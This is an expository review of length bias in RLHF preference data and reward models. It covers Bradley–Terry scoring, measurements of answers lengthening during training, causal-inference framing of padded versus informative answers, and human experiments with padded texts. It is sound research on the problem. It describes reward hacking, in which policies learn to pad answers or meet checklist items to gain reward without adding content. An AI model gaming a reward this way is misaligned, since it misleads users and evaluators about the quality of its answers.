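# Separating length bias from genuine length preference with counterfactual and matched response pairs

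## How length gets into preference data and reward models

Developers often rank and train language models using comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In many datasets of these comparisons, the longer answer wins more than half the time. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, human judges preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and model judges 64%.

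A length effect is any change in a judgment that goes with a change in answer length, whether or not the judgment is wrong. Someone who wants a full explanation and picks the fuller answer has a genuine length preference, as does someone who wants one line and picks the shorter answer. Length bias is a length effect that counts as an error under some stated standard, such as when a judge rewards padding (words that add no information). Both can produce the same tally of choices, so researchers have tried to separate them by rewriting answers to change only their length, adjusting scores statistically, and changing how models learn from the comparisons.

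### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the answer that the judge preferred. No one can label every answer a model might write, so developers use the pairs they have to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the recorded choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

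$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of zero gives 50%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge preferred A and 1.31 if the judge preferred B.

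The formula doesn't mention length, but length can help a reward model satisfy it. In the dialogue dataset used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs. A reward model given only which answer is longer would fit those labels best by always scoring the longer answer ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, higher. It would be wrong on 42% of pairs, which is still better than chance. A real reward model also has the text as input, but it must combine everything into one score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* counts length among the ingredients of that score, along with helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and taste.

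### Why a longer answer wins

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and three possible answers.

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water. | 7 |
| Padded | Great question! Boiling an egg is a kitchen classic, and getting the timing right really does matter. For a firm yolk, you should leave the egg in boiling water for ten to twelve minutes. In other words, somewhere between ten and twelve minutes should give you the firm yolk you want. | 51 |
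| Informative | Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, for a large egg straight from the fridge. Take a minute off for a small one. High in the mountains, allow longer, because water boils at a lower temperature. Then put the egg in cold water, which stops the cooking and makes peeling easier. | 51 |

A judge might prefer a 51-word answer to the seven-word one for four reasons. The most obvious is that the longer answer contains more correct information. This can explain a win for the informative answer, which includes advice on size, altitude and cooling, but not for the padded one, which gives the same advice as the short answer twice.

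Whether a user wants detail is a separate matter from whether the detail is correct. Someone who is busy cooking has no use for the remark about mountains, even if it is correct. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, though not every user does, and that training aims at the average of many people's preferences. The standard Bradley–Terry model does not represent differences between users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, points out that the model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values.

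A judge may also take length as a sign of effort or quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer to a question and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They varied the length of the explanations; for one of the three models, the median was 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short. Long explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers of about nine words. Participants rated their confidence rather than choosing between two answers, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it decides a preference pair.

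The last possibility is that the judge favours length for no reason it would endorse. For example, a person might pick the padded egg answer, but would change their mind on noticing the repetition. A reward model whose score rises with every added sentence, regardless of content, is another example if we go by what its developers would endorse.

By most standards, preferring a longer response because it gives more information or wanted detail is a genuine preference. By nearly any standard, favouring length for no endorsed reason is a bias. Using length as a sign of quality is harder to classify. If longer answers in a dataset really are better on the whole, a hurried judge who goes by length will be right more often than not, but will still wrongly prefer padded answers.

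Actual ratings mix these reasons together. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models*, a medical benchmark on when to replace an arthritic hip, assessors compared chatbot answers with a clinical guideline. Each doubling of an answer's word count was associated with 16 times the odds of a higher rating for accuracy and 33 times the odds for comprehensiveness. Longer answers may have rated higher because they had room for more of the guideline. But the assessors saw the full answers, and the researchers could not exclude a halo effect, in which length itself makes an answer seem more comprehensive. Ratings like these cannot separate the two explanations, because length and content changed together.

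### How a model gains reward by writing more

The reward model's main use is in training another model, the policy, which writes the answers. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity that PPO maximizes is

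$$R(x,y) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The constant λ sets how strict the penalty is.

Suppose the reward model scores the padded egg answer 0.4 above the short one. Padding can then raise the policy's reward by 0.4, minus the penalty, without adding any facts about eggs. Some sampled answers will be longer by chance, and these will score slightly higher on average, so each update will make similar answers more likely. Useful detail may raise the reward more than padding does, but the detail has to be correct, while the policy can pad its answer to any prompt.

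Reward scores do not necessarily keep rising with length. Zhao and colleagues fitted the relation between length and score in their reward models and found that scores rose steeply with length among short answers and more slowly among long ones. In some cases, scores fell slightly for the longest answers. With a curve like this, the incentive to add words is strongest when answers are short.

### The early measurements

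Researchers noticed early on that answers grew longer during RLHF, and many treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of the improvement in reward came with the added length. They trained policies based on LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to open questions, with human labels. Stack contains technical answers from the StackExchange sites, with upvotes deciding which answer is preferred. RLCD contains dialogues with synthetic labels. A model wrote both answers, and for one of them it was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

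They grouped answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average score before and after training within each bucket. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, estimates how much the reward rose at equal length. The rest of the rise came from a shift towards longer answers. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall and by 0.02 at equal length.

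| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and score, among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share that went with greater length | 98.0% | 46.6% | 72.8% |

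The WebGPT figure for equal-length answers rests on little data, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets held answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. The share at equal length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so the overall pattern was similar.

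A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a target length and fell as answers got longer or shorter than that. A panel of simulated judges then compared the policy's answers with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. In these comparisons, the learned reward was little better than length alone, but the judges were language models and may themselves have favoured length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

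The judges must have responded to more than length, however. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and did better. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is because of the penalty for straying from how the starting model writes. Repetitive filler strays far, so a policy that has to write longer answers under this penalty may end up writing more descriptive ones. If they are right, some of the gain associated with length was a gain in content.

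In the table, WebGPT has the weakest tilt towards longer answers in its labels but the strongest correlation between length and score in its reward model. Singhal and colleagues looked at how the reward model changed during training to find out why. On most pairs, its predicted probability that the preferred answer would win stayed near 50%. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and when it was confidently wrong, the shorter answer was usually the preferred one. The reward model seems to have learned to favour length from a minority of easy pairs and applied that to the rest.

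Balancing the preference data by length did not reliably help. The researchers discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The results were more encouraging on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons against the policy trained with the standard one.

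None of this shows that the length effect is a bias. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues allow that people may legitimately prefer longer and more informative answers. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) were less cautious in *Loose lips sink ships*. They scored 4,000 answers with a reward model, found that scores rose strongly with length, and concluded that this contradicted human intent because length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is. That standard is reasonable, but a correlation between length and score does not show that the reward model violated it.

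### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 numbers come from small models and the reward models of that time, and should not be taken to describe current ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that an older one still rewards verbosity, while several newer ones penalize it and sometimes overcorrect. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, also reports a milder relation between length and score. A reward model ranked five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It put the longest first for 30.8% of prompts, where chance would give 20%, and length and score had a correlation of 0.31. That correlation pools all the prompts, while Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, so the two correlations are not directly comparable. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise reports that human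 preference data favors longer answers only modestly.

The pressure towards length has also appeared in newer kinds of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies rewarded for meeting a checklist. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and longer answers met more of the items that require something to be present. They also made more claims, each of which could be false. This evidence is again correlational. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a strong length bias in reward models that score each step in a chain of reasoning.

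Penalizing the policy for length is not enough either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fixed amount of reward per token while training a small model. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

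Tests for length bias have also become more targeted. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs from a large collection of human votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher on such a pair disagrees with the voter, which the test counts as an error. The test excludes all pairs in which the longer answer won, which are the ones where the voter's reasons are unclear.

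## What observed comparisons cannot show and what an intervention adds

A vote for the longer answer does not show why the judge chose it. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, the long answer wins about 65% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this win rate corresponds to a score difference (or log-odds) of about 0.6, because 1/(1 + e^−0.6) is about 0.65. At least three different situations could have produced these votes.

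### Three worlds with the same votes

In world A, judges care only about content, and the two answers in each pair have equally good content. But the judges mistake length for a sign of better content, which adds 0.6 to the longer answer's score. In world B, the content is again equal, but the judges want longer answers, perhaps because they are learning the language and like an explanation that goes over the same point twice. The extra length is worth 0.6 to them. In world C, length itself has no effect on the judges. The longer answers contain more useful information, which is worth 0.6.

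| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the longer answer from content | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Advantage from length itself | 0.6, by mistake | 0.6, because judges value it | 0 |
| Wins for the longer answer in the dataset | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Wins for the longer answer when only padding differs | 65% | 65% | 50% |

Any particular list of 10,000 votes is equally probable in all three worlds. Ten million pairs would give a more precise estimate of the 65% but would not favour any of the three explanations. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, calls an effect nonidentifiable when the observed data are compatible with several values of it. Here, the effect of length could be 0.6 or zero. The effect is the same size in worlds A and B, which differ only in whether it is a mistake.

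A regression on the votes has the same problem. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents a statistical framework for checking automated graders, uses the difference in token length to predict which answer wins and labels its coefficient "length bias". With votes like these, the coefficient would be positive and the same size in all three worlds, including world C, where length has no effect.

### What a padded pair reveals

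An experimenter can tell world C from worlds A and B by writing new answers. The experimenter pads a short answer and asks judges to compare the padded version with the original. The two answers are a matched pair because they differ, as far as possible, only in length. In world C the padded answer wins 50% of the time, since the judges respond only to content and the content is the same. In worlds A and B it wins 65% of the time. With 1,000 such pairs the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the experimenter could easily tell 50% from 65%.

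Real judges may fall in between. If the padded answer won 57% of the time, the log-odds would be 0.28, and length would account for a little under half of the original 0.6, assuming the effects of length and content are additive. The padded answer might also win less than half the time, because repetition annoys people.

Existing answers rarely differ in length alone. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, picture natural answers as points on a surface in a space of content and length. Moving along the surface to a longer answer usually changes the content too. Changing only the length means leaving the surface and writing something that people or models would not normally write. For a similar reason, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that researchers deliberately vary the features of answers when collecting preference data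 instead of gathering whatever comparisons arise.

A padded answer may read oddly, and a judge may react to the oddness as well as to the length. But even a perfect set of padded pairs would not distinguish world A from world B, because judges in both worlds add 0.6 to the longer answer whatever it contains, and so vote the same way on every possible pair. The experiment rules out content as an explanation but does not show whether the remaining effect is an error or a genuine preference.

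### Telling error from value

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a general version of this result. They study judges who may share a bias towards some attribute of an answer, such as being much longer than the other answer in the pair. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1)+\theta_k\delta_1-r(y_2)-\theta_k\delta_2\big)$$

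Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The term r is the answer's true value, δ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is the judge's bias towards the attribute.

Suppose y₁ is the longer answer and the content is equal. If the extra length adds v to the true value, the score difference is v + θ_k. The votes depend only on this sum, so they fit world A (v = 0, θ_k = 0.6), world B (v = 0.6, θ_k = 0) and a mixed world (v = 0.2, θ_k = 0.4) equally well. Votes on padded pairs depend on the same sum, so adding them does not separate v from θ_k.

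The votes show how judges differ from one another. If one judge adds 0.9 to longer answers and another adds 0.3, the first favours length by 0.6 more than the second. But the votes don't show which judge, if either, is unbiased.

How a developer resolves this can greatly affect training. Ferrara and colleagues work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the votes without a separate reward model. If a developer reclassifies an amount c of the judges' shared lean towards length from bias to true value, the policy's odds of writing the longer version of an answer over one without the extra length are multiplied by e^(c/β). Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With c = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 400, though both classifications fit the votes equally well.

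By default, their method keeps the policy's rate of long answers where it was before training, in effect treating the judges' shared lean as bias. On a dataset with real annotators, it removed about half of the lengthening that ordinary DPO produced. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the annotators' situation was closer to world A or world B. The labels do not determine whether to treat the lean as bias, and Ferrara and colleagues call that choice "a normative decision."

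Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the same behaviour can come from many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them, and that favouring simple combinations does not reliably pick out the true one. Simplicity is therefore not enough reason to prefer the theory that people want what they pick over the theory that they want one thing and pick another. Some assumption about what counts as an error has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

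A researcher could try to tell world A from world B by asking the judges to look again. Judges in world A might change their votes on noticing that an answer repeats itself, while judges in world B would not. This is useful evidence, but it relies on one of several possible standards for error, in which the second vote is the judge's real preference and the first is a mistake.

| Standard | Preferring the longer answer is an error when | What the standard presupposes |
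|---|---|---|
| Verified correctness | the shorter answer is right and the longer one is wrong | Someone can check the answers, and correctness matters more than anything else that differs between them |
| The user's stated wish | the user asked for a short answer | The user said what they wanted and would still want it after reading both answers |
| Considered expert judgment | experts who read both closely prefer the shorter one or see no difference | The experts largely agree, and length does not mislead them too |
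| Later outcomes | the user would have done better with the shorter answer | Someone can measure the outcome and trace it to the answer |

Verified correctness is the easiest of these to quantify. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 points. But the measure cannot classify a preference between two correct answers, and worlds A and B differ in exactly those preferences.

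A user's wishes can cover these cases, but votes do not usually record them. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public website, run by the French government, where people write their own prompts and vote on the answers. It warns that longer or more confident answers may win even when the information is of similar quality, and that this is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer. A prompt that asks for one sentence shows what length the user wants, but many prompts give no such instruction.

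Studies of model judges often use human judgments as the standard. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, looks at comparisons that human annotators called a tie but model judges did not. The judges picked the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the human ties are right, this is a length bias. But the annotators' judgments also varied with length. In Hindi, they preferred the longer answer for relevance 85.6% of the time. A model judge that copied the annotators' mistakes would show no bias by this standard.

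Experts may have better reasons to favour length, but they also disagree with each other. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of evaluating legal work, using outputs built to different levels of quality. The better outputs were mostly longer, which the paper considers natural in law, where good work deals with edge cases and details. It estimates that about 66% of the better outputs' advantage over chance is associated with length, but cautions that this is not necessarily bias. An individual annotator agreed with the majority of the others on 66.2% of judgments, so one expert's vote is a weak standard for calling another judge wrong.

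A written rubric reduces reliance on any one person's overall impression. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) scored medical answers against a rubric that included accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were generally longer, even when they were no better on the safety-critical criteria. This supports calling the preference an error if the judges were supposed to assess safety, but less so if they wanted a clearer explanation.

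Outcomes are further removed from anyone's impression of the text. A cook who follows either the short egg answer or the padded one will boil the egg for the same time and get the same yolk. If the yolk is the only outcome considered, preferring the padded answer does no harm. That preference is an error only if the outcome also includes the cook's reading time.

### The causal graph and three effects of length

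A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, helps define what a padded pair measures. The prompt affects both content and length, because a hard question needs more information and more words. Content and length both affect the judgment, though the arrow from length may have zero strength, as in world C. The arrow between content and length can run either way, because a writer with more to tell may need more words, and a writer who has to fill a page may add facts.

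Content is a confounder if it affects both length and the judgment, because it can then make them correlate even when length has no effect on the judgment. It is a mediator if length affects content, since longer answers then win because of the information they add. Kim and colleagues use a similar graph that allows influence in both directions. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences in question difficulty, but not differences in the answers' content.

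Let J be the score a judge gives an answer, and let L be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The raw comparison is the average score of long answers minus the average score of short ones, E[J | L = 1] − E[J | L = 0]. This mixes every reason why long and short answers differ. A causal effect instead compares what would happen to the same answer at two lengths. Write J(l, c) for the score it would get with length l and content c, and C(l) for the content it would have at length l. The total effect of length on one answer is

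$$\text{TE} = J(1, C(1)) - J(0, C(0))$$

The content is free to change with length, so the total effect includes whatever the additional words bring. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all the answers of interest:

$$\text{ATE} = E[J(1, C(1)) - J(0, C(0))] = E[J \mid do(L=1)] - E[J \mid do(L=0)]$$

The expression do(L = 1), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone makes the answer long, as opposed to finding one that is already long. The controlled direct effect fixes the content at some value c for every answer:

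$$\text{CDE}(c) = E[J(1, c) - J(0, c)]$$

In slides on mediation, the Australian biostatistics group ViCBiostat (2020) describes this as the effect that remains when the mediator is the same for everyone, and warns that it can correspond to an unrealistic intervention. The intervention is easier to imagine for text, since a writer can pad an answer without adding facts.

Suppose that in world C a writer who has to produce a longer answer adds facts worth 0.6. The average treatment effect of length is then 0.6, but the controlled direct effect is zero. An experimenter who told the writer only to "write more" would see the longer answer win 65% of the time in all three worlds, so the results would distinguish the worlds no better than the original votes did. The padded pair separates world C from the others because it estimates the controlled direct effect. Length can also be the mediator in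 an analysis, as in the AlpacaEval benchmark, where the question is how much of a model's win rate comes from its writing longer answers.

Researchers do not always use these names in the same way. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) measure the average treatment effect of an attribute on a reward model's score, but they define the two versions of an answer as identical except for that attribute, so their quantity is an average of direct effects. They create the versions by having a language model rewrite each answer twice, to cancel unintended changes.

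The result also depends on which answers a researcher starts from. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect among answers that already have the attribute from the effect among those that lack it:

$$\text{ATT} = E[J(1)-J(0) \mid L=1], \qquad \text{ATU} = E[J(1)-J(0) \mid L=0]$$

Let J(1) and J(0) be the scores of the long and short versions of an answer. For long answers, the difference J(1) − J(0) is what they would lose if someone shortened them. For short answers, it is what they would gain if someone lengthened them. These two effects need not be equal. Zhao and colleagues found reward curves that flatten as answers get longer. With such curves, adding 50 words to a seven-word answer could change the score more than cutting 50 words from a 500-word answer.

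### Adjusting for content without an experiment

Rewriting answers takes effort, and researchers already have large collections of natural ones. They can instead measure the content of these answers and compare long and short ones whose content is similar. They can't adjust for the full text, even though it seems to contain everything needed, because two answers with identical text also have the same length, which leaves nothing to compare. This violates what statisticians call overlap, the requirement that answers alike in every adjusted respect can still be either long or short.

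Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way around this. They divide a text, in theory, into a part that reflects only the attribute of interest, a part that reflects only other features, and a part in which the two interact. They discard the first and adjust for the rest. Their target is a version of the controlled direct effect:

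$$\text{CDE} = E_{X_{A\wedge Z},X_Z \mid A=1}\big[E[Y \mid X_{A\wedge Z},X_Z,do(A=1)] - E[Y \mid X_{A\wedge Z},X_Z,do(A=0)]\big]$$

A is the attribute, Y is the outcome and Z stands for the other features. X_Z is the part of the text that reflects only the other features, and X_{A∧Z} is the part that reflects both the attribute and the other features. The formula compares the outcome with and without the attribute while the rest stays the same, and averages over texts that have the attribute.

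A language model learns to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if the attribute were present and once as if it were absent. The analysis adjusts for these two predictions, which stand in for everything else in the text that matters to the outcome, so no one has to mark those parts by hand.

Gui and Veitch used this to test whether financial companies were more likely to respond to customer complaints within 15 days if the complaints were polite. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response in that time. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was an increase of 20 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 23). The reversal shows how much adjustment can matter, but it does not prove that the new estimate is right, because no one knows the true effect. In simulations where the true effect was known, the 95% confidence intervals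 contained it only 57% to 87% of the time.

The method relies on assumptions that are harder to meet for length than for politeness. The text must contain everything that affects both the attribute and the outcome, and answers with similar content must sometimes be long and sometimes short. If long answers nearly always contain more information, there are few natural answers to compare, and someone has to write the missing ones.

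Adjustment can also produce a result that only reflects an assumption. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates data in which length has no effect on human preference. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The human preference is twice the content quality plus random noise. The reward model has access to the length and a noisy measure of content quality, but not the true quality.

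Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so each added unit of length raises the reward by that amount even if the content is no better. The weight is positive because the content measure is noisy. Engagement raises both content and length, so length gives further evidence of how good the content is. If the content measure had been exact, the weight on length would have been zero.

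Fokoué then fits an adjusted model using double machine learning, which uses length to predict both the content measure and the preferences, then works with what those predictions leave unexplained. The adjusted model gives length a weight of about zero, which is correct in this simulation.

But suppose the judges had genuinely valued length, and their preference was twice the content quality plus 0.5 for each unit of length. Removing everything that length predicts from the preferences would remove the 0.5 as well. The adjusted model would again give length a weight of zero, when the correct weight is 0.5. The procedure would give the same result in worlds A, B and C. Fokoué shows that the adjustment works when length has no value, so this result supports using it only if one already has grounds to believe that length has no value.

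### "Make it longer" is several treatments

An experiment has a related weakness, because its result depends on what the experimenter adds. Here are four ways to lengthen the seven-word answer about boiling an egg.

| Addition | Example | What changes besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "In other words, ten to twelve minutes." | The answer becomes redundant |
| Pleasantries | "Great question!" | The tone becomes friendlier |
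| An example | "A large egg from the fridge might take eleven." | The advice becomes easier to apply |
| A caveat | "High in the mountains, allow longer." | The advice covers more cases but may sound less certain |

A judge may like one of these additions and dislike another, so "the effect of making the answer longer" has no single value. Making the answer longer fails the condition that epidemiologists call consistency, which requires a treatment specific enough for each person to have one definite outcome under it. Hernán (2016) discusses this condition in *Does water kill?* VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, explain that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that a treatment has only one version.

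Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides on Hernán's paper, uses the London cholera epidemic of 1854 to show how to make a vague causal question precise. "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague to answer. Lundberg adds details until the question is about drinking one mouthful from the Broad Street pump during a particular eleven-day period, with no rehydration treatment for any diarrhoea that follows, compared with using only other pumps. Hernán advises adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

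*Causal Inference* gives an example closer to the problem of length. A man gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. Had he gained the same 20 kilograms by eating more, he would have lived past 50. The effect of "gaining 20 kilograms" depends on how he gains them. Similarly, the padded and informative egg answers are both 44 words longer than the short one, but a judge might reject the padded answer and choose the informative one.

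Two teams could therefore get different results from the same rewriting instruction. Suppose repetition changes a judge's score by −0.2, examples by +0.8 and caveats by +0.3. If one team's rewriting model lengthens 50% of its answers with repetition, 30% with examples and 20% with caveats, the average effect is 0.2. If another team's model uses repetition for 20%, examples for 60% and caveats for 20%, the average is 0.5. Each team would have correctly measured the effect of its own mixture, but not the effect of length itself. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, changing the rewriting instruction changes the attribute under study.

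*Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a reply in this debate, disputes that such effects are undefined. It holds that causal relations exist independently of any intervention, and that manipulation is only a convenient way to study them. Lundberg's slides present Pearl's related argument that a correct causal graph already defines the effect, and that any vagueness means the graph is not detailed enough. For length, both positions would require much the same thing. A detailed enough graph would need separate variables for repetition, examples and caveats, and an experimenter following Hernán would need to specify which of them to add.

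The distinctions matter less if a judge reacts to an answer's size without reading it closely. *Causal Inference* makes a similar point about obesity and job discrimination. An employer responds to how an applicant looks in a photograph, so the biological cause of the applicant's weight may be irrelevant. If a hurried judge sees only that one answer fills the screen, repetition and useful detail may have the same effect, although a careful reader will respond to them differently.

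For padded pairs, a more precise instruction might be to add 40 to 50 words that restate facts already in the answer, without making new claims or changing the tone or formatting. Researchers would still have to agree on whether a closing summary counts as padding, because it meets all these conditions but may help a reader remember a long answer.

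## Experiments in which people judge answers of altered length

Most data on how people respond to length comes from answers that happened to differ in length. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected three human votes on each of 21,690 pairs of answers, written by 30 language models in ten Indian languages. The longer answer won slightly more often. Its advantage grew as the difference in length rose to 100 words, then shrank. People favoured the longer answer slightly more than GPT-4 did on the same pairs.

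Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, because language models were still weak in these languages. If so, quality changed along with length. Researchers can try to prevent this by altering the length of a text themselves.

### Padding that adds nothing

The human experiment that comes closest to testing pure padding used peer reviews. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, and lengthened each one by hand. They repeated the review's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, turned box headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in prose. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755.

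They then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference to rate either the original or the padded version of one review, without mentioning that they were studying length. On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. When one rating of each version of the same review was picked at random, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). That is close to the 65% in the hypothetical worlds A and B, where length itself affects the judgment.

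Raters also scored their agreement with four statements about the review on a five-point scale. Padding had the largest effect on agreement that the review "covers all the required aspects", which rose by 0.83 points. Agreement that the reviewer understood the paper rose by only 0.25 points. The coverage result is easier to call an error than the overall score result, because coverage depends on what the review contains. Someone might value a wordier review, but repeating a summary does not make a review cover more. The copied abstract arguably made some summaries fuller, although the raters could read the abstract in the paper itself.

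No one in this experiment saw both versions. A person comparing the two side by side would probably notice that one repeats itself, so the result may not carry over to preference pairs.

### Answers lengthened by a language model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people longer and shorter versions of the same answers, and people usually preferred the shorter one. The study covered five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For length, the researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o was then told to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, and afterward to shorten the result. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other, as in Reber and colleagues'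 method.

Three people judged each pair. Each had to choose one answer or a tie and justify the choice in writing. The majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. With so few pairs, a rough 95% interval runs from 24% to 44%, all of it below half. On the same pairs, four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average.

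The judges often disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the judges were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Overall, they leaned against the longer versions, but the majority vote on any single pair is weak evidence of what other people would choose.

It is also unclear what they were voting against. The paper's example of a length rewrite is about the health benefits of exercise. The short answer has ten words: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long answer has 41. It refers to stronger muscles as "muscular fortification", and it also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day, suggests jogging or cycling, and mentions resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol.

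So this pair differs in facts and technical vocabulary as well as length. A reader might prefer the long answer for its advice on how much to exercise, or reject it as pompous. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to add jargon, people preferred the result only 20.9% of the time. If many of the length rewrites resemble the published example, jargon could account for much of the longer answers' losses, and the 33.7% would reflect GPT-4o's particular way of lengthening an answer.

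This may also be why the result is the opposite of the one for peer reviews. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges saw both texts, had to explain their judgments, and were reading short replies to simple questions. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation of the reversal is still a guess.

### Retraining reward models to match the judges

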